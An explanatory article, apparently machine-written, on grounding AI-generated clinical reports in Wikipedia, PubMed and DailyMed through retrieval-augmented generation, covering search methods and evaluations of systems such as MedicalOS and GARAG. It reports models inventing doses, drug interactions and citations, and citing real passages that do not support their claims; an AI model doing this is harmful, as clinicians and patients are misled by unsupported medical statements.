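# Grounding AI-Written Clinical Reports in Wikipedia, PubMed and DailyMed

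## Why clinical text is tied to outside sources

Grounding means tying what a language model writes to identified sources outside the model. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Developers now use these models for clinical paperwork, and many of their systems first search medical literature, drug information or an encyclopedia, then list the results alongside the text.

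Clinical text takes several forms. A medical report sets out a patient's history, examination findings, test results and planned treatment. A discharge summary covers the diagnoses, tests, management and follow-up for one hospital stay. Clinicians usually compile the summary by hand from an electronic record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. A medication recommendation names a drug and gives its dose, frequency, duration and cautions. Patient instructions explain how to continue care at home.

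*MedicalOS* (Zhu and Wu, 2025) presents a prototype that produces several of these documents for simulated patients. One report is for a patient with fever, cough and chest pain three days after gallbladder surgery. It has seven sections, its impression is possible pneumonia or a surgical complication, and it lists its outside sources, which the system draws from Wikipedia and PubMed. For pneumonia, the system recommended clarithromycin, 250 mg every 12 hours for 7 to 14 days, with a link to DailyMed.

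PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research articles, mostly as abstracts. The same library runs DailyMed, which publishes drug labels, the official prescribing information for medicines in the US. Clinical reference works, such as the online collection StatPearls, summarise for working clinicians how to recognise and treat a condition. Wikipedia is a general encyclopedia that anyone can edit.

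### What a model writes from memory

A model can write all of these documents without looking anything up. Training leaves it with numerical weights but no library to consult, so when it writes from training alone (its memory), it produces likely wording. If asked for a treatment threshold, it will give a plausible number even if its training text didn't establish the right one.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. To explain such errors, they considered how well a model's own probabilities can separate valid statements from errors in a set containing half of each. They proved that the model generates errors at a rate of at least about twice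 its error rate on this sorting task, minus two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that met a date once or never has no means of sorting it correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

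Much of prescribing looks like the birthday case, because a reader can't work out from a drug's name how often to give it. Later training could in principle teach a model to decline such questions, but the usual tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues also extend the analysis to models that search for information.

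Outdated statements have a different cause, because they were once correct. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its verdict. Eight models answered from memory, and each gave the old verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. The measure is rough, because there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) and a model could give the old one by simple error. But Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that they often relied on reviews that were many years old. They could inspect the training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older reviews appeared in it more often than newer ones, which have had less time to be repeated online.

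Newer models do better but still sometimes choose outdated advice. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from guidelines whose advice had changed between versions. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, rather than dropping sharply at the date where a model's training text ends, probably because recent guidelines have had less time to accumulate mentions. A recent training date therefore does not reliably mean that a model knows current medical advice.

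Models also invent specifics. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a trial in which a model checked 213 prescriptions from memory. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 42 of them: 19 cases of wrong dosing advice, 16 drug interactions that were not in the package insert, and 7 false indications (uses the drug is not meant for). *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites earlier work on interpreting seizures in which some models fabricated the literature they cited for their own reasoning.

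### The patient's record and medical knowledge

A clinical document can be wrong about the patient or about medicine in general. Facts about the patient can be checked against the patient's record (notes, test results, the transcript of a visit), but general medical claims need to be checked against outside sources such as research articles, guidelines and drug labels.

A test case from Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, makes the difference concrete. A 36-year-old man has chronic hepatitis B, a viral load of 3,000 IU/mL and a raised level of the liver enzyme ALT. Suppose a model writes:

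- "His viral load is 30,000 IU/mL." This is wrong about the patient, and his laboratory result shows it.
- "At 3,000 IU/mL he falls below the WHO treatment threshold of 20,000." This is wrong about medicine. The World Health Organization's 2015 guideline used that figure, but its 2024 guideline lowered it to 2,000, and he now qualifies for treatment. His record could be perfect and nobody would find the mistake in it.

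Grounding here concerns the second sentence. Fidelity to the patient's record is a separate task with its own tests. For example, clinicians in a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a physician and one by a model (*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*). They rated the two about equally correct but the model's less complete. The comparison tested how well a model summarizes a hospital stay but did not test whether it knows the current threshold for treating hepatitis B.

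Error taxonomies also separate conflicts with the patient's record from errors of medical fact. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a system for detecting medical hallucinations, has one category for text that contradicts the patient's notes, another for incorrect medical facts, and a third for invented findings or citations. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, similarly separates retrieval systems that search the medical literature from those that use the electronic record. Retrieval studies use outside sources more often than patient records. Of the 251 studies that Yang, Wong and colleagues reviewed in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (2025), 90 used biomedical literature, 68 used clinical guidelines and 34 used patient records.

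A single sentence in a clinician's note can draw on both kinds of source, because the note interprets as well as records. For example, a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, and the note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis although nobody said those words. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model write notes from 100 visit transcripts and then had an automated checker look for unsupported claims. Under a rule requiring explicit wording in the transcript, the checker flagged 35.2% of claims. Under a rule allowing reasonable medical inference, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators marked. The work comes from Augnito, a vendor with an interest in low error counts, but the human figure suggests that literal checking overcounts. Some claims fail under either rule,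 such as a note that calls a condition alcohol-related when the patient denied drinking.

The word "hallucination" has more than one meaning. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the checkers compared the text with.

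### Retrieval-augmented generation

The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model writes, the system searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for short passages, and a component called the retriever ranks them by how well they match the question. The model then receives the best-ranked passages together with the question.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The researchers split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They connected these to BART, a small language model by today's standards, and trained the combined system with five or ten passages per question. Human judges compared pairs of quiz questions written by the RAG system and by BART alone. They found the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of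 pairs and the BART question more factual in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues proposed using the method with a medical corpus, but also warned that Wikipedia, like any outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

Medical versions followed within a few years. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) lists the early ones, including Almanac, which searched curated guidelines and treatment recommendations; Clinfo.ai, which answered clinical questions from PubMed; and OpenEvidence, a commercial service that many clinicians now use. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), Xiong, Jin and colleagues put PubMed, StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia into one toolkit, MedRAG, so that researchers could compare them as corpora. Report generation became one of the main uses. Yang and colleagues found that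 only 24 of their 251 studies looked at safety.

### Three aims that come apart

Developers expect grounding to keep the text current, reduce errors and let readers check it, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (2025), a survey of 143 papers by He, Zhang and colleagues.

Keeping up to date is the most direct of the three, since adding a new guideline to a corpus requires no retraining. Siepmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 a few days after the WHO published its 2024 hepatitis B guideline, using five invented cases where the old and new advice differed. Seven physicians rated the answers, which agreed with the new guideline in 51% of ratings when the model worked from memory and 91% when the guideline was attached. The experiment was small, and because the researchers gave the model the right document, it didn't test whether a search would have found it.

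Evidence that grounding reduces errors comes from comparisons such as the prescription trial. When the same model received knowledge from the package inserts, the number of prescriptions with a hallucination fell from 42 to 10, or from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the remaining ten errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. Grounding also makes the text easier to check, because a clinician who doubts the clarithromycin dose can look it up on the label.

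A system can achieve any of these without the others. In the MedicalOS tests, giving the model access to outside sources raised its diagnostic score only from 84.70% to 84.98%, but it gave the reports sources that a reader could open. The score is a coarse measure of how close the model's diagnosis comes in meaning to the correct one, and it does not cover treatment advice. A much larger gain, to 90.24%, came when the system could also request examinations and test results, which provide facts about the patient.

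Text that is easy to check can also be badly out of date. Lewis and colleagues showed this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018. Using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders but only 4% of the 2018 office-holders. Similarly, a hospital that leaves an old guideline in its corpus risks getting advice that matches its citation but that no current guideline supports, even if the model works correctly. According to the review *A roadmap for medical large language models*, reliability depends on whether the collection is complete and regularly updated.

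A current source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guideline advice by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by 3.15. In one failure they examined, the search returned the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly. Most of GPT-5's answers from memory were both current and correct, but they came with no source for a reader to open.

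"Fewer errors" can mean less hallucinated content or more accurate answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, several models answered questions on a German guideline for oral and maxillofacial surgery, with and without retrieval, and an automated judge scored the answers. Retrieval cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, but accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models, with little or no measurable gain in the strong ones. Reporting only the fall in hallucinations could therefore suggest that a strong model's answers had become much more accurate, when the main change was that they contained less hallucinated content.

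## How a report with sources is produced, step by step

MedicalOS, the prototype that Zhu and Wu tested on simulated patients, connects a language model to a hospital's files through a fixed set of tools. The model picks a tool, reads the result and then picks the next one.

1. The model plays a primary care doctor and questions the patient. The system saves the transcript in the patient's folder, which may already hold earlier records, and moves the folder to a specialty such as cardiology if the patient needs further examination.
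2. The system extracts up to three key terms from the conversation and uses them to find relevant sections of Wikipedia and PubMed.
3. The model writes a report in seven sections: patient identification, medical history, examination findings, test results, treatment plan, progress notes and discharge summary. The report also lists its outside sources.
4. The model reads its own report and decides whether to request an examination, such as a chest CT.
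5. When a result arrives, the model merges it with the old report and writes a separate file explaining what changed and why.
6. The model reconsiders the specialty and, if the patient should move, writes a referral report with its reasons and a section called "Points for Attention".
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the model rates its confidence in the diagnosis above 7 out of 10, or until it has used up its allowance of four examinations.
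8. The system takes the most likely diagnosis from the latest report, consults DailyMed or Wikipedia, and drafts medication recommendations with doses, cautions and side effects. The folder then returns to the central patient database.

Steps 2 and 8 use outside sources. The medication draft can give a link for an individual drug, but the report has one source list for the whole document, so a clinician who doubts a sentence in the treatment plan has to work out which source, if any, it came from.

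The medication step also depends on the earlier steps. If the report names the wrong disease, the system can look up a suitable drug for that disease, copy its label correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment. A label can support the dose of clarithromycin, but it can't confirm that the patient has pneumonia.

Zhu and Wu don't name the language model or explain how the system ranks what it finds. Comparable systems use a handful of standard search techniques, and each affects which sources a report cites.

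### What three keywords leave out

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has had fever, cough and chest pain for four days. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has severe kidney disease, and once had a dangerous allergic reaction to penicillin. A program asked for three key terms would reasonably choose "fever", "cough" and "chest pain".

A search on those terms will return general pages on chest infections and perhaps on blood clots in the lung. It won't return anything on antibiotics for people who can't take penicillin, lower doses in kidney disease, or drugs that interfere with warfarin, because the query leaves out her allergy, kidney disease and warfarin use. Those facts matter most for choosing her treatment. Searching for "pneumonia", "penicillin allergy" and "kidney disease" would return better material, but nobody has diagnosed pneumonia yet.

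PubMed normally looks for articles that match every search term, so a query with eight terms may return nothing where a shorter one would return some articles.

The wording of a search also affects the results, because PubMed compares each term with its own list of subject headings, which librarians and software assign to articles. According to *PubMed's Automatic Term Mapping Enhanced* (National Library of Medicine (NLM) Technical Bulletin, 2004), a search for hay fever becomes a search for the heading "hay fever" or for the words themselves. Some everyday phrases match no heading. NLM's training guide *Using PubMed in Evidence-Based Practice* gives "gut health" as an example and advises trying a synonym. A program that searches only once, using the phrase the model extracted, can't do that, although some newer systems rewrite the query before or after the first search.

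The search uses only the three keywords, but the model may still have the whole conversation when it writes the report. If so, it can mention the allergy and the kidney disease, though it will have no source for how they should change the treatment and will fill in that advice from memory. The report will still list its sources, but the list won't show which advice came from memory.

The timing of the search can cause a similar problem. MedicalOS takes its key terms from the first conversation. Zhu and Wu say that later updates merge new results into the old report, but they don't mention a new search. If MedicalOS doesn't search again, a report that now depends on a shadow on a lung scan would still cite pages about the patient's first symptoms.

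### Splitting documents into passages

Systems search short passages because a reference article on a disease covers its causes, symptoms, tests, treatment and outlook, while a question about dosing concerns only a paragraph or two. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical retrieval, uses a version of StatPearls with 9,300 documents split into about 301,200 passages, roughly 32 each. MRAG's 23.9 million PubMed records are left whole because abstracts are already short.

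Short passages match a specific question well but can lose their context. "Halve the dose" is dangerous advice if "in patients with severe kidney disease" is in the previous passage. Long passages keep the context but mix several topics, which makes them harder to rank and gives the model more irrelevant text.

Developers reduce the damage by overlapping neighbouring passages. Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, split StatPearls into passages of up to 4,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. A token is a word or part of a word, so 4,000 tokens fill several pages.

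Another option is to split documents at their section headings. *CLI-RAG* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) describes a system that writes progress notes from a patient's hospital record. It splits each source note at headings such as "Assessment" or "History of Present Illness", then divides long sections by length. It tags each passage with the patient, date, note type and section. It labels text without a recognised heading "Unlabeled" so that the text stays searchable. This method would also suit drug labels because their headings follow a standard order.

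### Ranking by words

Keyword search relies on an inverted index, which lists, for every word, the passages that contain it. The usual formula for ranking those passages is BM25. It goes through the words in the query and adds up a score for each:

score = sum over query words of IDF × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lavg is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. Developers choose the constants k₁ and b, often setting k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8.

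IDF gives rare words more weight. Suppose a corpus has a million passages, all of average length, and k₁ is 1.5. If 50,000 passages contain "fever", its IDF is 2.94. If only 500 contain "cholecystectomy" (removal of the gallbladder), its IDF is 7.60. A passage that mentions cholecystectomy once scores 7.60 × 1/2.5 = 3.04, while a passage that mentions fever ten times scores 2.94 × 10/11.5 = 2.56. Each repetition adds less than the one before, and "fever" can never add more than 2.94 to a passage's score. The part of the formula with L keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

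BM25 works well for exact terms such as drug names. It fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing, such as "gallbladder removal" and "cholecystectomy". It also ignores word order, so a passage about patients with "no fever" counts as a match for fever.

### Ranking by meaning

Embedding search tries to solve the problem of different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes the lists for all passages in advance and computes one for the query when it arrives. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which treats each list as a direction in space and measures how closely two directions agree:

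cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + …) × √(d₁² + d₂² + …))

A similarity of 1 means the query and passage point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For a query (3, 4) and a passage (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) would also score 0.96, because only direction counts. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The biomedical question-answering system in *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) uses 1,024 for each PubMed abstract.

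The embedding model has to learn which texts belong together. MedCPT, a model for medical search, learned from 255 million clicks in PubMed's search logs, according to *MRAG*. Its training moves a query's embedding closer to that of an article a user clicked and further from those of other articles.

Comparing a query with tens of millions of passages one by one would be slow, so many systems use an approximate index, which examines only the most promising part of the collection. A search can then take about 3 milliseconds even with billions of passages, but it may occasionally miss the best match.

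However, a passage can be similar in meaning to the query and still give the wrong answer. Sentences stating the old and new WHO thresholds for treating hepatitis B would differ by a single number, so their embeddings would probably be very close, and the ranking would have little basis for placing the current one first. Negation can cause the same problem, as in "safe in pregnancy" and "not safe in pregnancy".

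Medical systems nevertheless rely mostly on embedding search. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 189 of the 224 studies that stated their search method used embeddings alone, 11 used keywords alone and 24 combined the two. Most of the embedding models were trained mainly on English text, which Yang and colleagues consider a serious limitation for guidelines and patient records in other languages.

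### Merging two rankings

A system that uses both keyword and vector search gets two ranked lists, and it can't simply add up the scores. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while a BM25 score can be 5 or 30 depending on the query, so the keyword score would usually determine the combined ranking.

One solution is to ignore the scores and use only each document's rank in each list. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) proposed giving a document 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list and adding the points. In the invented example below, each list contains only three passages, and a passage gets no points from a list it isn't in.

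| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Points | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 | 1 |
| B | 2 | not listed | 1/62 = 0.0161 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 | 2 |
| D | not listed | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 3 |

Passage C is first in neither list, but it scores higher than D, which is first in the embedding list. On longer lists, with the constant at 60, any passage in the top 61 of both lists scores higher than one that is first in one list and absent from the other. This usually filters out odd results, but it can also push the only passage that names a rare drug far down the ranking if the embedding search missed it.

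Cormack and colleagues chose 60 after a pilot test and found that the exact value mattered little. Across standard test collections, their method did about 4% to 5% better on average than the best single ranking and two other ways of merging.

Other systems keep the scores but put them on a common scale. *VerifAI* (2026), an open-source search engine for biomedical questions, divides each method's scores by that method's top score and then weights the two sets of scores. Keerthana and Gupta also use a weighted sum of BM25 and cosine similarity. Unlike a ranking, these approaches preserve how far ahead the best result is, but developers have to choose the weights.

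### Live queries and prebuilt indexes

A system can query PubMed while the clinician waits or search its own copy. Live queries go through an interface run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which maintains PubMed. According to NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010), a search returns a list of article numbers, 20 by default. The program then makes a second request for the abstracts. NCBI allows 3 requests per second, or 10 for users who register for a key.

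Searching PubMed through its programming interface can give different results from searching on the website. The website corrects spelling, but the interface does so only if the developer adds a separate request, so a keyword the model misspells may find little or nothing. The website also sorts results by relevance unless the user chooses another order. NCBI warns that the interface's default order may differ, so a developer who wants the most relevant articles first should request that order.

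PubMed's relevance ranking has two steps, described in *Best Match* (Fiorini, Canese and colleagues, 2018). BM25 ranks the matching articles, then a second program, trained on users' past clicks, reorders the top 500. The second program's most important signals include how often people have used an article, when it appeared and what type of article it is, none of which directly measures the strength of the evidence. In a test with real users, 39% of searches led to a click on one of the first 20 results, compared with 36% under the older relevance formula. Fiorini and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a rough guide, because people click on irrelevant articles and overlook relevant ones.

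A system can improve on a live search by sorting the results again. *MedSEBA* (2025), which answers medical questions from published studies, adds synonyms to the query, takes PubMed's top 50 papers and keeps the 20 whose embeddings are closest to the question. Sorting again can't recover a paper that PubMed didn't return.

A prebuilt index avoids this by making the whole collection searchable by meaning. *Beyond Retrieval* built one because it found PubMed's keyword-based interface too limiting. Its index contains embeddings of the 2025 edition of PubMed, which had about 39 million records before duplicates and records without abstracts were removed.

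However, the copy goes out of date. Sarvari and colleagues downloaded StatPearls on 2 March 2025, so their index lacks later revisions until someone rebuilds it. A live search picks up new articles at once, but it may return different sources for the same case from one month to the next, which makes errors harder to reproduce. A clinician reading the report needs to know which method the system used and, for a prebuilt index, the date of the copy.

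### Results on 214 simulated patients

Zhu and Wu tested MedicalOS on 214 cases across 22 specialties from AgentClinic-MedQA, a dataset for simulating consultations. Each case has a known diagnosis, plus examination findings and test results that the system receives only if it requests them.

| What the model could use | Diagnosis score | Stated confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 84.70% | 6.21 |
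| Conversation and outside sources | 84.98% | 5.50 |
| Conversation, outside sources and tests | 90.24% | 7.19 |

The diagnosis score measures closeness in meaning, not the share of patients whom the system diagnosed correctly. Zhu and Wu computed it as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the system's diagnosis and the true diagnosis. A system that answers "bacterial pneumonia" for a patient with viral pneumonia would score well, although the two need different treatments. Even unrelated diseases can score well above zero, since their names are both short medical phrases. Zhu and Wu report no comparison score for wrong diagnoses, so readers can't tell from the scores how many of the 214 diagnoses were right.

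The score was 0.28 points higher with outside sources. Zhu and Wu give no margin of error, and the score fell slightly in four of the eleven specialties they list separately (dermatology, neurology, cardiology and oncology). The largest gain was 2.13 points, in lung disease. These results provide little evidence that reading Wikipedia and PubMed improved the diagnoses.

The model's confidence fell from 6.21 to 5.50 when it had outside sources. The pages may have listed other diseases with the same symptoms, which would be a good reason for caution, or they may have been irrelevant. Zhu and Wu conclude that the ability to request tests is critical for confident decisions. But the full system's average confidence of 7.19 is hard to interpret, because it partly reflects the system's rule of requesting tests until its confidence passes 7. The model also rates its own confidence, and Zhu and Wu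 didn't check whether its confident diagnoses were more often right.

Test results clearly improved the diagnosis score, even though the simulation supplied them imperfectly. Of 415 requests, 87 matched nothing in the patient's data. For others, the system substituted the nearest available result, such as an abdominal examination for an abdominal ultrasound. In 50 cases the system used four examinations, at which point it had to give a diagnosis even if it was still unsure. Its referrals were weaker. It chose the right specialty at the first attempt in only 50% of cases, and in 62.15% once it had test results.

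Zhu and Wu judged the medication recommendations by counting them. They instructed the system to recommend three medicines for each patient, and it did so in 202 of the 214 cases. Nine patients got two recommendations, one patient got one, and two got none. The system usually followed the instruction, but some patients may need only one drug or none. Zhu and Wu didn't check whether the doses were right, whether the drugs suited the patients, or whether the cited pages contained the advice. They didn't check the citations in the medical reports either.

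### Drafting the diagnosis first

Sarvari and colleagues reverse the order of steps used for the MedicalOS report. In their method, generation-assisted retrieval-augmented generation (GARAG), the language model GPT-4.1 reads the patient's record and lists possible diagnoses before any search. The system then searches StatPearls by embedding similarity for each diagnosis and retrieves the four best passages. GPT-4.1 receives the record again with those passages and writes a management plan covering tests, treatment, supportive care and risks. The program turns each reference into a link to the StatPearls article.

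For the invented 74-year-old, GARAG would search for pneumonia and for a blood clot in the lung rather than for fever and cough. Sarvari and colleagues argue that this also works better than turning the whole record into a single query, because one embedding of a long record blurs its details, a problem they call "information dilution". The argument is plausible, but they published code for an ordinary RAG version without reporting how well it did on the same cases.

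Their closest comparison comes from a different task, assigning billing codes to 958 hospital admissions. GPT-4.1 found 17.95% of the correct detailed codes per admission from memory, and 20.63% when it listed the diagnoses first and then searched the official code list for each one. There was no significant difference for broader categories of code. This suggests that searching after drafting helps with fine detail, but the test didn't compare the method with a search on the whole record.

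Sarvari and colleagues tested GARAG on 21 cases written by the medically qualified members of the team. They ran each case three times and had a language model grade the results. Of the 63 plans, 62 met all four criteria: correct references, no duplicates, proper formatting and a plan appropriate to the case. The other plan failed because reference 3 appeared before reference 2.

This is weaker evidence than a 98.4% pass rate suggests. Three of the six authors work for Rhazes, the company that sells a product containing GARAG, and a fourth used to. The number of cases is small, as they acknowledge, and repeating a case tests consistency without adding variety. The reference check showed that the references led back to real StatPearls articles, as expected, since the program builds the links from the files it has just retrieved.

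With this design, the search can only find material on diagnoses the model has already proposed. If the model misses the blood clot, the system will retrieve good passages on pneumonia and write a well-referenced plan for the wrong condition. MedicalOS runs a similar risk when it looks up drugs for the most likely diagnosis. Searching on symptoms is vaguer, but it can turn up a disease the model missed.

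The retrieved text can also be long. Four passages of up to 4,000 tokens each can total 16,000 tokens per diagnosis, or 80,000 for five. Only a small part of that may matter for the patient, so some systems filter the passages before the model reads them.

*Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a system that looks for a source at each step of the reasoning. Its model, DxDirector-7B, breaks a diagnosis into a series of questions. The system searches an index of PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks with each question and adds the most similar paragraph to the final text as a numbered reference. This makes the report easier to check than one with a single list of sources for the whole text. But the system matches paragraphs to the question, so a cited paragraph may cover the right topic without supporting the model's answer.

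## When retrieval improves the text and when it makes it worse

A search can give a model facts it may lack, but it can also give it irrelevant text. Researchers can measure the net effect by comparing answers written with and without the search, but that comparison doesn't show where errors arose. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care and found that only 47 tested the search separately (*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*).

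Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check every stage from the search to the finished answer in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised).

### Following the evidence from search to answer

The study used 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, answered each question twice, once from memory and once with conventional RAG. Conventional RAG searches once with the original question and gives the model all the top-ranked passages.

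Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published systems so they could build a typical one. Their search used MedCPT, the embedding model trained on PubMed clicks. The corpus combined PubMed, StatPearls, 18 textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and each search returned 16 passages.

They judged everything against must-have statements, the individual facts that an adequate answer has to contain. Clinicians had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from explanations written by experts, and its choice of which facts were essential matched a medical student's 80.9% of the time. The 200 questions had 1,924 must-have statements, nearly ten each.

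Nine medical students and nine doctors (residents and clinical fellows) made 80,482 judgements. The students compared each of the 16 passages with each must-have statement for its question (30,784 judgements) and matched the references in the answers to the retrieved passages (26,032). The doctors judged whether the statements in the answers were true (15,970) and whether the answers covered the must-have statements (7,696). They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used a search.

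A second annotator repeated a sample of each task. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.926 for matching references but only 0.512 for judging whether a statement was true. Small differences in factuality therefore call for some caution.

### Three measures of a search

Kim and colleagues scored the search in three ways, where k is the number of passages counted from the top of the ranking:

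- Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that support at least one must-have statement.
- Coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.
- Miss@k is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages supports any must-have statement.

Partial support counts in all three.

For example, the question might be how to manage suspected pneumonia in the invented 74-year-old with a penicillin allergy, severe kidney disease and a warfarin prescription. An adequate answer has to contain four facts: she needs a chest X-ray to confirm the diagnosis, she should avoid penicillin, her antibiotic dose needs adjusting for her kidneys, and her warfarin needs closer monitoring during treatment. The search returns four passages.

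| Rank | Passage | Must-have statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to diagnose pneumonia | Chest X-ray |
| 2 | Who should have a pneumonia vaccine | None |
| 3 | What pneumonia looks like on an X-ray | Chest X-ray |
| 4 | Antibiotics that interact with warfarin | Monitor the warfarin |

Three of the four passages are relevant, so Precision@4 is 75%. They support two of the four facts, so Coverage@4 is 50%. The third passage raises precision but not coverage, because the first already supports the same fact. Despite the 75% precision, the model has received nothing on her allergy or her kidneys.

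If all four passages for a second question are irrelevant, its precision and coverage are both zero. Averaged over the two questions, Precision@4 is 37.5%, Coverage@4 is 25%, and Miss@4 is 50%.

### Most of the evidence never reached the answer

In the real test, only 21.8% of the 16 passages were relevant, or about three and a half per question, and for 31% of questions none were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 27.8% for the exam cases and 53.6% for the patient questions. Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly and lowered precision.

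Kim and colleagues attribute this to how embedding search ranks passages. It favours text that resembles the question, but the text most like a case description may not be what a doctor needs. For a child with fever and rash, the doctor may need a passage on the blood test that separates two possible infections, even if that passage doesn't look much like the case. Replacing MedCPT with a newer general-purpose embedding model didn't consistently help.

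Sometimes the search returned passages on the wrong subject. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it found passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used them in its answer.

More was lost when the models chose what to cite. GPT-4o gave 4.9 references per answer and Llama gave 4.5. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0% of those that Llama cited. This is about twice the rate expected from choosing at random among the passages they received, but most of the cited passages still contained none of the facts the answer needed. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, and Llama's covered 22.1%.

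Even when given real sources, the small model, Llama, added references of its own in 34.5% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 11.1%. Kim and colleagues searched for a sample of these added references and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

These figures measure whether a passage contains a fact that the answer needs, not whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it.

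### What happened to the answers

An answer counted as fully factual only if every statement in it was true. GPT-4o's share of such answers fell from 68.0% without the search to 62.0% with it, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of true statements fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was larger for whole answers because a single false statement disqualifies an answer. Coverage of the must-have statements fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 points for Llama.

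GPT-4o's answer about ibuprofen contains the kind of error that a real source can cause. The model wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose and cited a pharmacokinetic study (one that measures how the body absorbs and clears a drug) in which participants took 400 mg. The study did not address which dose was safe. A reader who checked it would find the same drug and dose, and could easily be reassured.

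Statements were true less often when they cited irrelevant passages than when they cited relevant ones. The gap was small for GPT-4o (95.2% vs. 97.1%) and larger for Llama (85.3% vs. 94.0%).

Completeness depended on whether the search had found the fact. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the evidence for each, then compared how well the same model covered them with and without the search.

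| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, memory → RAG | Llama-3.1-8B, memory → RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

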